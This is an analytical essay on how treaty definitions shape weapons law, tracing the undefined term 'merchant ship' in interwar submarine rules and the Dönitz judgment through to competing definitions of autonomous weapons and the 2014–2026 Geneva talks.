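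Lord Lee, another British delegate, asked what "commerce destroyer" meant. Root believed it covered the whole process, from attack to seizure, but warned that going into detail would produce statements ordinary people could not understand. Masanao Hanihara of Japan asked whether the ban also stopped submarines from enforcing a blockade, and Root said he thought so. He recalled that Germany had declared a blockade of the whole English Channel, and argued that if blockades were an exception, a government could use the word "blockade" and "the rule would disappear".

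The piracy clause was also unclear. Sir John Salmond, who represented New Zealand, assumed that it applied only to breaches of Article 1, and Root and the chairman agreed. The delegates expressed this by placing the clause directly after the articles it enforced, but the treaty does not explain the order. The Naval Institute's article on the treaty pointed out that a foreign court might try a sailor on a capital charge during a war without having studied the conference minutes.

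### "Merchant ship" left undefined

Schanzer had also asked for a definition of merchant craft, so that a commander would know whether he could attack, for example, a regularly armed merchantman. Root answered that in all the history of international law "no term had been better understood". Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* quotes him as adding that a definition would only weaken and confuse it. In Hart's terms, Root was right about the core, because anyone would have called an unarmed freighter carrying grain for its owner's profit a merchant ship. But the armed merchantman Schanzer asked about was in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the term applies.

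*Submarine War* (1922), a dispatch from Washington in the *Taranaki Daily News*, describes how the matter ended. The French announced that they had fresh instructions from Paris but would not press for a clearer definition. The Italians kept arguing, and the British insisted that they would arm merchant ships in wartime even under the new rules. The delegates then passed the resolution and left each country to decide the question for itself when it was at war.

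Britain had much to gain from leaving the term undefined. A freighter with a gun could drive off or sink a submarine that surfaced to give a warning, and if the freighter still counted as a merchant ship, the submarine had to surface anyway. Wilson notes that the American government admitted in 1916 that arming merchant ships placed submarines under restrictions that "did not seem just or reasonable". Without a definition, all five governments could sign. Britain would probably have rejected one that excluded armed ships, and France and Italy had reason to resist one that included them, because it would have made submarines nearly useless against British trade.

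Hanihara thought it clear that vessels giving military assistance to the enemy ceased to be merchant vessels. Root did not contradict him, and said that the ban in Article 4 applied so long as a vessel "remained a merchant vessel". As the Naval Institute article on the treaty showed, this left open whether a ship would lose its protection by carrying a few soldiers, using its radio to help the enemy, sailing under the enemy's orders, trying to avoid a search, joining a convoy or carrying a gun. A submarine commander often had to search a ship to find out whether it was protected, yet Article 4 seemed to deny him the force he needed to make it stop.

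The same article borrows an example from *The Great Pacific War*, a novel by the naval writer Hector Bywater. After a Japanese merchant ship blows up in the Panama Canal, an American submarine orders another Japanese merchant ship nearby to stop, fires on it when it flees, and takes it into port. Japan complains that this breaks the treaty. The American government answers that the ship was suspicious and that a surface warship could have done the same. The article is sympathetic to the American answer but finds no clear support for it in the treaty. It suggests that a country which had wanted to abolish submarines would see such vagueness as "a virtue rather than a fault", since it could press for the widest reading.

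France signed the treaty but never ratified it. The British Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, told the House of Commons that the other four signatories had ratified it and that it had never come into force because of France (Hansard, 1930). Mallison and Mallison write that the others also refused to ratify it, which appears to be a mistake. An article from the Naval Submarine League suggests that France refused because it saw submarines as a counterweight to the larger surface fleets of the other powers, especially Britain's.

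### Article 22 and the jurists' note

Britain tried again to abolish submarines at the London naval conference of 1930, this time with American support, but France and Japan would not agree. The conference limited submarine tonnage and adopted a shorter rule on how navies could use submarines, Article 22 of the *London Treaty on Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armaments* (1930). The article required submarines to treat merchant ships as surface warships had to. No warship could sink or disable a merchant vessel without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. The ship's boats counted as a place of safety only if nearby land or another vessel made the people in them safe in the existing sea and weather. The two exceptions were "persistent refusal to stop on being duly summoned" and "active resistance to visit or search".

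Article 22 omitted the Washington text's piracy clause and its ban on commerce destroyers. Omitting the ban removed the contradiction in the earlier text. MacDonald told the Commons that the new article stated established law. Article 22 has no provision for settling disputes, and when a member asked whether the rules included one, MacDonald said that he had better have notice of the question.

The Naval Institute's article from the 1930s criticized the exception for ships that refuse to stop. It argued that the older law had let a warship use force to halt a fleeing ship, but never to sink it merely for fleeing. Under the new rule, it said, a submarine could torpedo a 50,000-ton liner for running away, whatever happened to the people on board. This probably overstates the change, because the older law already accepted sinking as a last resort against a ship that would not stop. The words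 "persistent" and "duly summoned" also suggest that a warship had to signal and fire warning shots first. But Article 22 defines neither term, and a submarine on the surface had good reason to rush these steps.

A committee of jurists at the London conference addressed the question that Root had dismissed. It recorded that "merchant vessel" did not include a ship taking part in hostilities at that moment in a way that made it lose a merchant ship's immunity. The committee thus confirmed that a ship could lose its protection by its conduct, and implied that the loss might be temporary. But the definition was circular, because it did not say which conduct ended immunity. A submarine commander could not tell from it whether a gun or a radio report was enough.

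The rest of the London treaty expired at the end of 1936, but the parties had agreed that Article 22 would remain in force indefinitely. On 6 November 1936 they signed a protocol that repeated the article word for word and invited other states to accept it. Wilson notes that Germany accepted first, on 23 November, and that 34 more states followed within a year or two. In September 1937 nine states met at Nyon in Switzerland to discuss submarine attacks during the Spanish Civil War, and declared that such attacks should be treated as piracy. By 1939 almost every maritime power had accepted the protocol, though they had never settled which ships it protected.

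### A gun, a radio, a convoy and a zone

A British freighter with one gun at its stern was not a warship in the traditional sense. *The Law of War and Neutrality at Sea* (Tucker, 1955) takes the traditional criteria from a 1907 Hague convention. A warship is under the direct control of a state and carries its markings, its commander holds a naval commission, and its crew is under naval discipline. British governments regarded stern guns as defensive because a ship could use them only while running away. After the First World War, a German-American claims commission held that a defensive gun, a naval gun crew, a route set by the navy and a convoy did not, even together, give a merchant ship a military character.

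The commission expressly declined to say whether Germany had been entitled to attack such ships. Tucker explains that this is a separate question because only a warship has the right to go out and fight, but any ship can make itself liable to attack by what it does. An armed merchant ship might therefore lose the immunity of a civilian vessel without gaining the rights of a naval one. It made little difference to a submarine commander that the owners called the gun defensive, since it could hit him when he surfaced to give the warning the rule required.

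Suppose instead that the freighter had no gun but had orders to ram submarines. Once it turned to ram, it was actively resisting, and Article 22 no longer protected it. Before that, it only had orders, and the jurists' note applied only to ships taking part in hostilities at that moment. On a strict reading, a submarine commander had to wait until the freighter turned towards him, when it might be too late to escape.

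Radio is more difficult, because a ship calling for help and a ship reporting to the navy may send the same message. A 1909 declaration made neutral ships that worked exclusively at sending intelligence for the enemy liable to the same treatment as enemy merchant ships, which normally meant capture. No state ratified the declaration, but many lawyers took it as a fair statement of custom. A freighter that reported one submarine while crossing the Atlantic had done much less than that. But if its government had ordered every captain to make such reports, the merchant fleet was acting as a lookout for the navy.

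The case for attacking without warning is strongest against a merchant ship in convoy. A submarine cannot surface and search the ship without first fighting the escort, so the merchant ship's captain has in effect refused the search in advance. This applies even to an unarmed ship carrying only food.

A neutral ship sailing alone through a zone that one side has declared dangerous has done none of these things, and neither exception in Article 22 depends on where a ship is. Germany argued in the First World War that announcing a zone gave neutrals fair notice to stay out. Mallison and Mallison find this logical, and compare the zones to the long-distance blockade that Britain enforced with surface ships. But if a government could remove a ship's protection by declaring a zone, it could escape the rule as easily as Root had feared it would by using the word "blockade".

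### The war of 1939 to 1945

The traditional law assumed that merchant captains would seldom act like combatants, and that those who did would do so by choice. Tucker points out that neither assumption held for long in the two world wars, as governments took over merchant shipping or controlled it closely. H. A. Smith, who lectured at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, wrote early in the second war that a genuine private merchant, trading in his own way for his own profit, was "not easily to be found".

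Mallison and Mallison quote Britain's *Defence of Merchant Shipping Handbook* of 1938, which allowed merchant captains to fire first if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking merchant ships without warning. Later instructions stated that the enemy had adopted this policy. Shortly after war broke out, the Admiralty armed merchant ships, put many of them in escorted convoys and ordered captains to report the position of any submarine they sighted. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had told captains to ram submarines if possible.

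Germany also followed the rules at first, at least on paper. Its navy copied the 1936 protocol almost word for word into the Prize Ordinance that guided submarine commanders. The naval command then loosened the restrictions in steps.

| Date | Ships that German submarines could attack without warning | What made a ship a target |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 1939 | Any ship, including neutrals, sailing without lights at night in the English Channel | Conduct and place |
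| By mid-October 1939 | Ships in convoy, and ships that refused to stop or used their radio on sighting a submarine | Conduct |
| 17 October 1939 | All enemy merchant ships | Nationality, because Germany expected them to resist |
| 1 January 1940 | Greek ships in a zone around the British Isles, and all ships in part of the Bristol Channel | Nationality and place |
| 6 January 1940 | All ships in an area of the North Sea | Place |
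| 18 January 1940 | All ships near enemy coasts where Germany could blame mines, except American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ones | Place and nationality |

Until mid-October most of these orders had at least some connection with what a ship was doing. The order of 17 October ended that connection for British ships, since a commander no longer had to see a gun or hear a radio signal before he fired. The January orders extended the same treatment to neutrals, whom Germany had warned in November that it could no longer take their safety for granted around Britain and France. The reference to mines suggests that the navy doubted its zones were lawful, since it would otherwise have had little reason to disguise a torpedo attack. The list of exempted countries seems to reflect German diplomacy rather than how those countries' ships behaved.

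Each side could justify its orders by the other's. Britain let its merchant captains fire first because Germany sank ships without warning, and Germany gave no warning because it expected the captains to fire on, ram or report its submarines. A definition that settled the status of an armed ship might have shown who broke the rule first. The later comparison of necessity and definition considers whether it would have restrained either navy.

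The United States set aside the 1936 rule all at once. On 7 December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, its Chief of Naval Operations secretly ordered the Pacific Fleet to "EXECUTE AGAINST JAPAN UNRESTRICTED AIR AND SUBMARINE WARFARE". Unrestricted submarine warfare means sinking merchant ships without the warning and search that the rule requires. Twenty years earlier, the advisory committee at Washington had predicted that the American people's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that tried it.

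The order was secret, so neutral ships had no notice of it. Mallison and Mallison think this mattered little, since hardly any neutral ships sailed the Pacific except Soviet ones travelling between Siberia and North America. They also argue that Japanese merchant ships were so integrated into the war effort that nobody could tell them from naval auxiliaries, the supply and transport vessels that serve a fleet. That may have been true of many of them, but the order covered every Japanese merchant ship from the first day, before any American submarine had tried to stop one.

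### The judgment on Dönitz

Karl Dönitz commanded Germany's submarines from the start of the war and its whole navy from January 1943. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of planning aggressive war, convicted him of waging it and of war crimes, and sentenced him to ten years in prison. The war crimes count included a charge of waging unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 protocol. The prosecution said Germany had done so from 3 September 1939 and had tried to hide it. Dönitz said his navy had always stayed within the law.

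The Tribunal declined to hold Dönitz guilty for his submarines' attacks on armed British merchant ships. It cited the ships' guns, their escorted convoys, their instructions to ram submarines, and their position reports, which it said had made them part of the navy's warning network. This was the closest any authority had come to answering Schanzer's question, but the judges limited their ruling to "the actual circumstances of this case". They did not say whether a gun alone would have been enough to remove a ship's protection, or whether an unarmed British freighter with no orders would have kept it.

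The Tribunal treated neutral ships in the declared zones differently, concluding that Dönitz's order to sink them there without warning violated the 1936 protocol. Germany had used such zones in the First World War, and Britain had copied them in retaliation. The states that wrote the rules of 1922, 1930 and 1936 therefore knew about the zones, yet made no exception for them.

Mallison and Mallison object that Article 22's silence about zones could equally mean that zones were lawful. This seems weak, because the article states a general prohibition and lists its exceptions. Their argument is stronger for neutral ships in British convoys, which a submarine commander could not distinguish from the British ships beside them. In the summer of 1940 Britain also began refusing port facilities throughout the Commonwealth to any ship without a British warrant, which pushed many neutral ships into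 British service. Mallison and Mallison conclude that no neutral ship in the Atlantic zones was still immune. But Germany had issued its orders for zones in January 1940, before the warrants existed. Dönitz's own lawyer told the Tribunal that ships trading for Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey had crossed the zone on agreed routes throughout the war, which suggests that the German navy recognised some neutral trade there as genuine.

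The Tribunal also convicted Dönitz for breaching the duty to rescue. He argued that a submarine's own security came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges accepted that this might be so, but said that a commander who could not rescue the people on a merchant ship could not sink it either and had to let it pass. Root had given much the same answer to Germany's First World War argument.

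On 12 September 1942, a German submarine commanded by Werner Hartenstein sank the *Laconia*, a British troopship carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners, south of the equator. Hartenstein called for help in uncoded messages and promised not to attack any ship that came. Dönitz sent other submarines, which picked up survivors and towed lifeboats towards Africa. Four days later, an American bomber attacked Hartenstein's submarine during the rescue, although it was flying a red cross flag. Dönitz then forbade his commanders to try to rescue the crews of sunken ships or to give them food and water. The Tribunal did not find it proven that Dönitz had ordered the killing of survivors, but said that his orders were ambiguous and deserved the strongest censure.

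The Tribunal found these breaches but did not base Dönitz's sentence on them, for two main reasons. The British Admiralty had announced on 8 May 1940 that it would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. And Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet, stated in written answers that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. The judges therefore treated the protocol as still binding but added no punishment for breaking it. Mallison and Mallison infer that Dönitz's sentence was based only on his conviction for waging aggressive war. That goes further than the judgment, which excluded the submarine offences from the sentence but not the other matters under war crimes, such as Hitler's order against captured commandos.

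The prosecution charged a breach of the protocol even though Article 22, unlike the Washington treaty, had no clause on trial and punishment. Dönitz's lawyer argued that the omission meant the naval powers had given up on using criminal law to solve the problem. The Tribunal rejected that argument when it convicted Dönitz, but it gave the lawyer part of what he wanted by imposing no sentence for the breach.

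### The 1936 rule in today's manuals

Article 22 is still in force for fifty-one states, and the Lieber Institute notes that governments have adopted no new treaty specifically on submarine warfare since the 1930s. Naval lawyers have filled some of the gap with manuals, which usually repeat that submarines must follow the same rules as surface ships. The American Law of War Manual adds that a rule "may apply differently" to submarines because they operate in different circumstances, but the Lieber Institute finds this of little practical help.

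The *San Remo Manual*, completed by a group of experts in 1994, deals with the category more directly. It borrows the idea of a military objective from a 1977 protocol written mainly for war on land. A ship is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. The manual lists conduct that can make an enemy merchant ship a target, including refusing to stop, sailing in an enemy convoy, assisting the enemy's intelligence system and carrying weapons that could damage a warship. A neutral ship does not become a target merely by being armed, and a government cannot escape its duties by declaring a zone. These rules settle most of the cases the delegates left open in Washington, although the manual does not bind states as a treaty would.

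The manual does not settle how much a ship's economic value counts. The difficulty, as the naval lawyer Robertson describes it, is that merchant shipping contributes greatly to a country's war effort, yet the traditional law treats the ships and their crews as civilian. The US Navy's handbook for commanders also allows attacks on enemy merchant ships that help sustain the war effort, if following the 1936 rule would put the attacking vessel in imminent danger or prevent it from completing its mission. Almost any search by a submarine near enemy aircraft might meet that condition. The condition comes close to Dönitz's defence at Nuremberg that a submarine's security came before rescue, which the judges rejected.

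The commander's judgment is also harder in a modern submarine. In the Second World War he could usually see his target, but raising a periscope near a capable warship is now extremely dangerous, according to the Lieber Institute. Commanders therefore have to identify many targets by sound, at long range, in seas where shipping traffic has grown by more than 300 percent since 1992. They may be able to tell that they are hearing a large cargo ship, but not whether it has a gun or which country's flag it flies.

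## Autonomous weapon: competing definitions and the systems they include

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles. Once the crew has switched it on, it can detect a threat, track it, open fire and check the result without further orders. The US Navy has used it since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. The US government counts Phalanx as an autonomous weapon, but the British government suggested in 2018 that it was not one. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported that international forums still had no agreed definition. Government experts in Geneva had provisionally agreed on a description in November 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but they kept changing its wording.

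Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends mostly on what its operator does, and above all on whether a person or the machine picks the target. Under the submarine rules, a merchant ship's protection depended instead on how the ship itself behaved.

### What it means to select a target

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's internal policy on autonomy in weapons, treats a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The original 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, had "human operator", and the 2023 version dropped "human". Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the directive still defines an operator as a person, so the change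 makes little difference.

The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons. According to DefenseScoop (2023), these are intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States said it had surveyed its own advanced weapons before writing its definition, which was meant to describe systems like Phalanx and the Aegis air-defence system. It opposes defining autonomy by how sophisticated the software is, arguing that the law of war likewise does not distinguish between rockets that burn solid fuel and those that burn liquid fuel.

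The ICRC's 2026 definition uses almost the same words, covering weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. But in 2015 the ICRC used "select" broadly, to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The British statement of 2018 separated detection from selection. It said Phalanx could detect a target using parameters a controller had specified, but could not both detect and select one based on its own reasoning.

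The British test is much harder to meet. Sari reports a widespread assumption that autonomous weapons compare what their sensors detect with a target profile, a description people wrote beforehand, rather than deciding for themselves what kinds of thing to attack. If a weapon that follows such a profile is not selecting its targets, few weapons in service could qualify as autonomous.

In June 2026 the White House ordered the Defense Department to update its directive within 90 days. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the department a week later, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The American definitions discussed here come from the 2023 version.

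### What the word "autonomy" combines

A modern weapon may automate its navigation, communications and equipment checks. Few people object to a missile that steers itself to coordinates a person chose. The ICRC therefore introduced the term "critical functions" for those that raise legal and ethical concerns, and most definitions now name selecting and engaging targets. Some add identifying them. In 2019 the Geneva experts referred to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of a target. Read literally, this wording would cover a weapon that performs only one of these functions by itself, and changing "or" to "and" would exclude many weapons.

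Definitions also differ on how precisely a person must specify the target beforehand. An operator can name one ship at a known position or describe a class of vehicles to look for. The directive's "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, falls between these. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* tests this phrase on a swarm of drones sent to attack a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

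The example also shows that a human decision becomes less reliable as time passes, the weapon travels further and the situation changes. None of the three definitions sets a limit on how long or how far a weapon may operate, though the ICRC wants such limits in the rules that would apply to autonomous weapons.

Neither the American nor the ICRC definition requires a weapon to learn. SPICE-250, a guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael, learns before the strike what types of target look like. A definition that required learning during the attack would exclude both SPICE-250 and Phalanx.

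The diplomatic term "lethal autonomous weapon system" raises the question of whether the weapon must be meant to kill. Phalanx fires at missiles, and other systems attack radars, although an attack on a radar may well kill its crew. In 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks removed a draft definition of "lethal" as the capacity to cause a person's death. The ICRC treats the intended target as more relevant to how an autonomous weapon should be regulated than to whether it counts as one. The ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and military aircraft.

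A drafter can combine any number of these features, and each added requirement makes the category smaller. If the definition covered only lethal weapons that learn while in use and cannot be called back, a government could probably support a ban without giving up anything it owned.

### Six test cases

The table applies the three definitions to six kinds of system. Governments have stated a position on only some of these systems, so the other entries are interpretations of the definitions' wording.

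| System | US directive (2023) | ICRC (2015 meaning of "select") | British statement (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Probably not, because it only reacts to contact | Arguable, because it detects a person and explodes | No |
| Phalanx ship-defence gun | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fire-and-forget missile | No, semi-autonomous | Not if a person chose the target | No |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Yes | Yes | Probably not, because people wrote the list of signals |
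| Drone that locks on after losing its link | Only if no person had chosen the target or group | Only if no person had chosen the target | Probably not |
| Targeting software whose output a person approves | No | No | No |

Sari would leave out mines because they apply no criteria and do not choose between targets. A pressure mine arguably does apply a crude criterion, weight. The question matters little, though, because mines already fall under a separate protocol to the CCW, the convention under which the Geneva talks take place.

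The fire-and-forget missile is harder to classify than it appears in the table. It needs no guidance from its operator after launch, and some versions find and lock on to the target only in flight. Normally the operator expects the missile to find one particular target. But Sari notes that an operator can widen the settings so that it may strike any target of a given type within a search area. The missile then comes close to selecting its own target, although its hardware has not changed.

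American statements about these missiles are hard to reconcile. The directive gives lock-on-after-launch munitions as an example of semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the target. Yet the United States told the UN that states had for decades used weapons that "can select and engage targets" without legal controversy, and it included these munitions among them. Counting them as autonomous makes the history of uncontroversial autonomous weapons look longer.

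The Harpy is the clearest case of a machine choosing its own target. It is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A crew can launch it without knowing where any enemy radar is. The Harpy compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library of hostile ones, dives on a match and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. Just Security dates this ability to the early 1990s.

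Drones that lose their radio link are difficult to classify because a human may have chosen the targets just before the link failed. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian operators used their screens to pick the final groups of targets at Russian airfields. If a drone then lost its signal, it could still adjust its course, use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and explode on impact. Just Security discusses this as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon attacking a group of targets.

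A UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions pursued retreating forces in Libya in 2020 without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the munitions were fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes. If there was no link at any point, whether the munitions were fully autonomous depends on what the operators had programmed them to look for, which outsiders cannot establish from the wreckage.

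Experts also disagree about Russia's V2U drone, which can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), first states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

### Software and human approval

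Sari does not count targeting software as an autonomous weapon because at least one human decision separates its output from an attack. Such software includes the American Project Maven, which detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora, which reportedly cross-checks intelligence sources to suggest targets to analysts.

This exclusion may rest on very little human involvement. The United States itself observed that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a system's recommendations exercises little, if any, judgment. An operator who sends a Harpy over a carefully chosen area may have thought harder about the attack. Yet all three definitions exclude the software because a person approves its recommendations, while two of them include the Harpy.

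CSIS proposes that the definition include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it is purely software that commands other weapons. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that directs it. Software that needs a person's approval for every strike would fall outside this definition, unless "can" includes software that would work equally well without the approval step.

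The same problem already exists for drones. Anduril, an American arms company, describes its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision on each attack. Just Security concludes that the drone is semi-autonomous because of how the military chooses to use it. The directive's wording is less clear, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select targets and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to attack only what an operator selected. A drone that could choose its own targets, but that the military uses only against targets an operator selected, would seem to meet both definitions.

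### Whom a broad or narrow category suits

None of the six systems clearly qualifies as an autonomous weapon under the British statement of 2018, so the category would consist mostly of future weapons. This definition suits a government that wants to support limits on autonomous weapons and keep its ship-defence guns. It also makes the limits easier to accept, just as the ban on expanding bullets was easier to accept for armies that had none.

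A broad category suits campaigners because rules for it would cover weapons that armies already use. In September 2025 Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that wants a treaty, urged governments to keep the description broad. The United States also favours a definition that includes Phalanx, but it draws the opposite conclusion, because a ban on the whole category looks unreasonable if it covers weapons that navies have used for decades without controversy. Campaigners can respond by proposing to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, as the ICRC does.

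A broad definition can also have little effect if the obligation attached to it is narrow. The American directive's definition covered weapons in service, but its strictest procedure, a review by senior officials before the military develops or fields a weapon, applies only to certain autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that, according to a department spokesperson in 2019, seven years after the directive's adoption, no weapon had yet needed this review. Senior officials can also waive it in cases of "urgent military need".

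### Why it matters legally who selects the target

The law of war gives a reason to care about target selection regardless of how sophisticated a weapon is. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, anyone who plans or orders an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari argues that nobody can finish this verification before launch if the weapon will select the target itself.

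*Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the Lieber Institute's summary of Sari's argument, divides the duty into four parts. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one the legal decision was about. Sari calls the last part individuation. An operator may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

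A person who picks a particular target can complete all four parts before firing. With a Harpy, people decide beforehand that active hostile radars are military objectives, build the library of signals and set how close a match has to be. But the confirmation has to wait until the weapon finds a radar, and no person is involved at that point. The same is true of proportionality, the rule against attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. An operator cannot weigh the harm to people near a target without knowing where the target is.

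The ICRC disagrees about the timing. It holds that people, not machines, must make the legal assessments. Since nobody intervenes after activation, users must be satisfied when they activate the weapon that every strike it might make would be lawful. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and duration would make that assessment realistic.

Sari objects that the ICRC also endorses a principle against classifying objects as military objectives in advance, because an attacker has to keep checking their status. He adds that if people had to make every legal determination before launch, but could make one of them only afterwards, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. The ICRC, however, would allow some of these weapons under restrictions.

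The ICRC's limits could still make the gap small in practice. If the only radars in an area belong to enemy air defences and no civilians are nearby, any match a Harpy finds is likely to be a lawful target. The limits help less with SPICE-250, which recognises vehicles or other objects by their appearance. The features it matches are, as Sari notes, proxies for the ones that matter in law, and a truck can look like a military vehicle without being one.

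Sari does not conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. He thinks a machine may do part of the verification if the operator can predict how it will perform and account for the result afterwards. When an attack needs a judgment the machine cannot make, the weapon could hand control back to a person, which slows the attack, or break off, which makes the weapon less useful. Sari accepts that current systems cannot reliably judge proportionality, so a restriction of this kind seems unavoidable wherever civilians may be present.

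His argument also leads to a definition under which a weapon would be autonomous if it, rather than the people planning the attack, determined the specific target. He would use only the terms "select" and "engage", and let "select" include identification. Otherwise, he warns, a government could exclude a weapon by giving a person a token part in one function.

### The reply that existing law is enough

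The United States answers that the law of war already regulates these weapons, because it places duties on people and does not require a weapon to make legal decisions. A commander may rely on a machine's ability to select targets, as on any other tool, but must do so in good faith and with due diligence. With six allies, the United States proposed draft articles that list factors relevant to this reliance, including how well the function is expected to perform, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. It also argues that more precise weapons can spare civilians, and that new restrictions could leave armies using less precise ones. Some delegations in Geneva held similar views, and the Group of Governmental Experts (2022) recorded "no further legal measures" as one of the options it had discussed.

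Sari and the American government agree that the law binds people and that people may rely on machines to meet their obligations. They differ mainly over what the machine is doing. American policy treats a weapon's decision to fire as a factual determination, whereas Sari thinks matching an object to a target profile combines fact and law.

A defender of existing law could also point to the word "feasible" in Article 57. An operator who cannot see what the weapon has found has arguably done everything feasible by choosing the area and the target profile carefully. But the operator chose a weapon that made further checking impossible. If that choice lowered the standard, an army could reduce its duty to verify targets by buying weapons that give it less information. The American requirement to consider the alternatives partly meets this objection, but each government still judges its own compliance.

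The appeal to decades of practice is also weaker than it looks because, as Sari points out, armed forces have used these systems mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Phalanx's record since 1980 is therefore poor evidence about a drone that has to pick out military vehicles in a town.

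## Agreeing on "autonomous weapon": the Geneva talks from 2014 to 2026

On 4 September 2026, twelve years after the Geneva talks began, government experts agreed by consensus on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Eleven weeks later, their governments could not agree to negotiate a treaty on such weapons. The description is closer to the American definition than to the British statement of 2018, and it probably covers several weapons already in service.

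### How the talks work

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties and five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. At yearly meetings, and at a larger review conference about every five years, they give the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) a mandate that sets what it may discuss and for how long. The group can only report back and make recommendations. To reach a binding rule, the parties would have to agree to negotiate and then agree on a protocol, which would bind only the states that ratified it.

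Diplomats held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first met in 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles do not define the weapons. By 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group had concluded that any characterization of the weapons must account for how the technology might develop.

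Later that year the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let delegates discuss what an instrument might contain without deciding whether it would be a treaty. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* called the mandate "weak and without ambition". The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a draft in 2024 that became known as the rolling text because he kept revising it. The group met formally for thirty days over three years.

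### Whether to define the weapon first

The group spoke of a "characterization" of autonomous weapons, which commits governments to less than a definition would. A treaty definition settles which weapons a government has promised to limit. The characterization in the rolling text came with a clause that left states free to change it later or to exclude certain types of system, so a government could accept the wording and still argue in a later negotiation that a weapon it owned should fall outside the treaty.

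This caution was practical, because governments can accept a broad category if the duties attached to it are light but will want a narrow one if the rule is a ban. The mandate left the legal force of those duties open, so delegates had to describe the category without knowing how strictly the weapons in it would be regulated.

There is still good reason to define the weapon first. A government cannot judge what a treaty would require of it without knowing which of its weapons the treaty covers. If the parties leave the term open, each may sign with a different meaning in mind, as the naval powers did with "merchant ship" in 1922. In January 2025 the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2025) found no consensus definition of these weapons. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed the definition among the main disagreements that October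 and doubted that the group would reach consensus.

Other governments thought the rolling text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement by 42 states saying so. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had taken this position by August 2026, including 66 CCW parties, just over half of all parties to the convention.

Ireland made the argument most directly on 31 August 2026, the first day of the group's last session. According to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Irish delegate thought it futile to seek a watertight characterization before negotiations and doubted that one existed. Bangladesh added that if states waited, the technology could overtake what they had already agreed.

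### What changed in the final text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 gives the wording that the group had provisionally accepted before its last year of work. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the main sentence of the final version, which is in paragraph 25 of the group's report. The last three rows of the table paraphrase the sub-paragraphs and, for the final text, rely on delegates' explanations.

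| Element | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The system | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| Its functions | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Loss of life | Not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
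| Human role | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |
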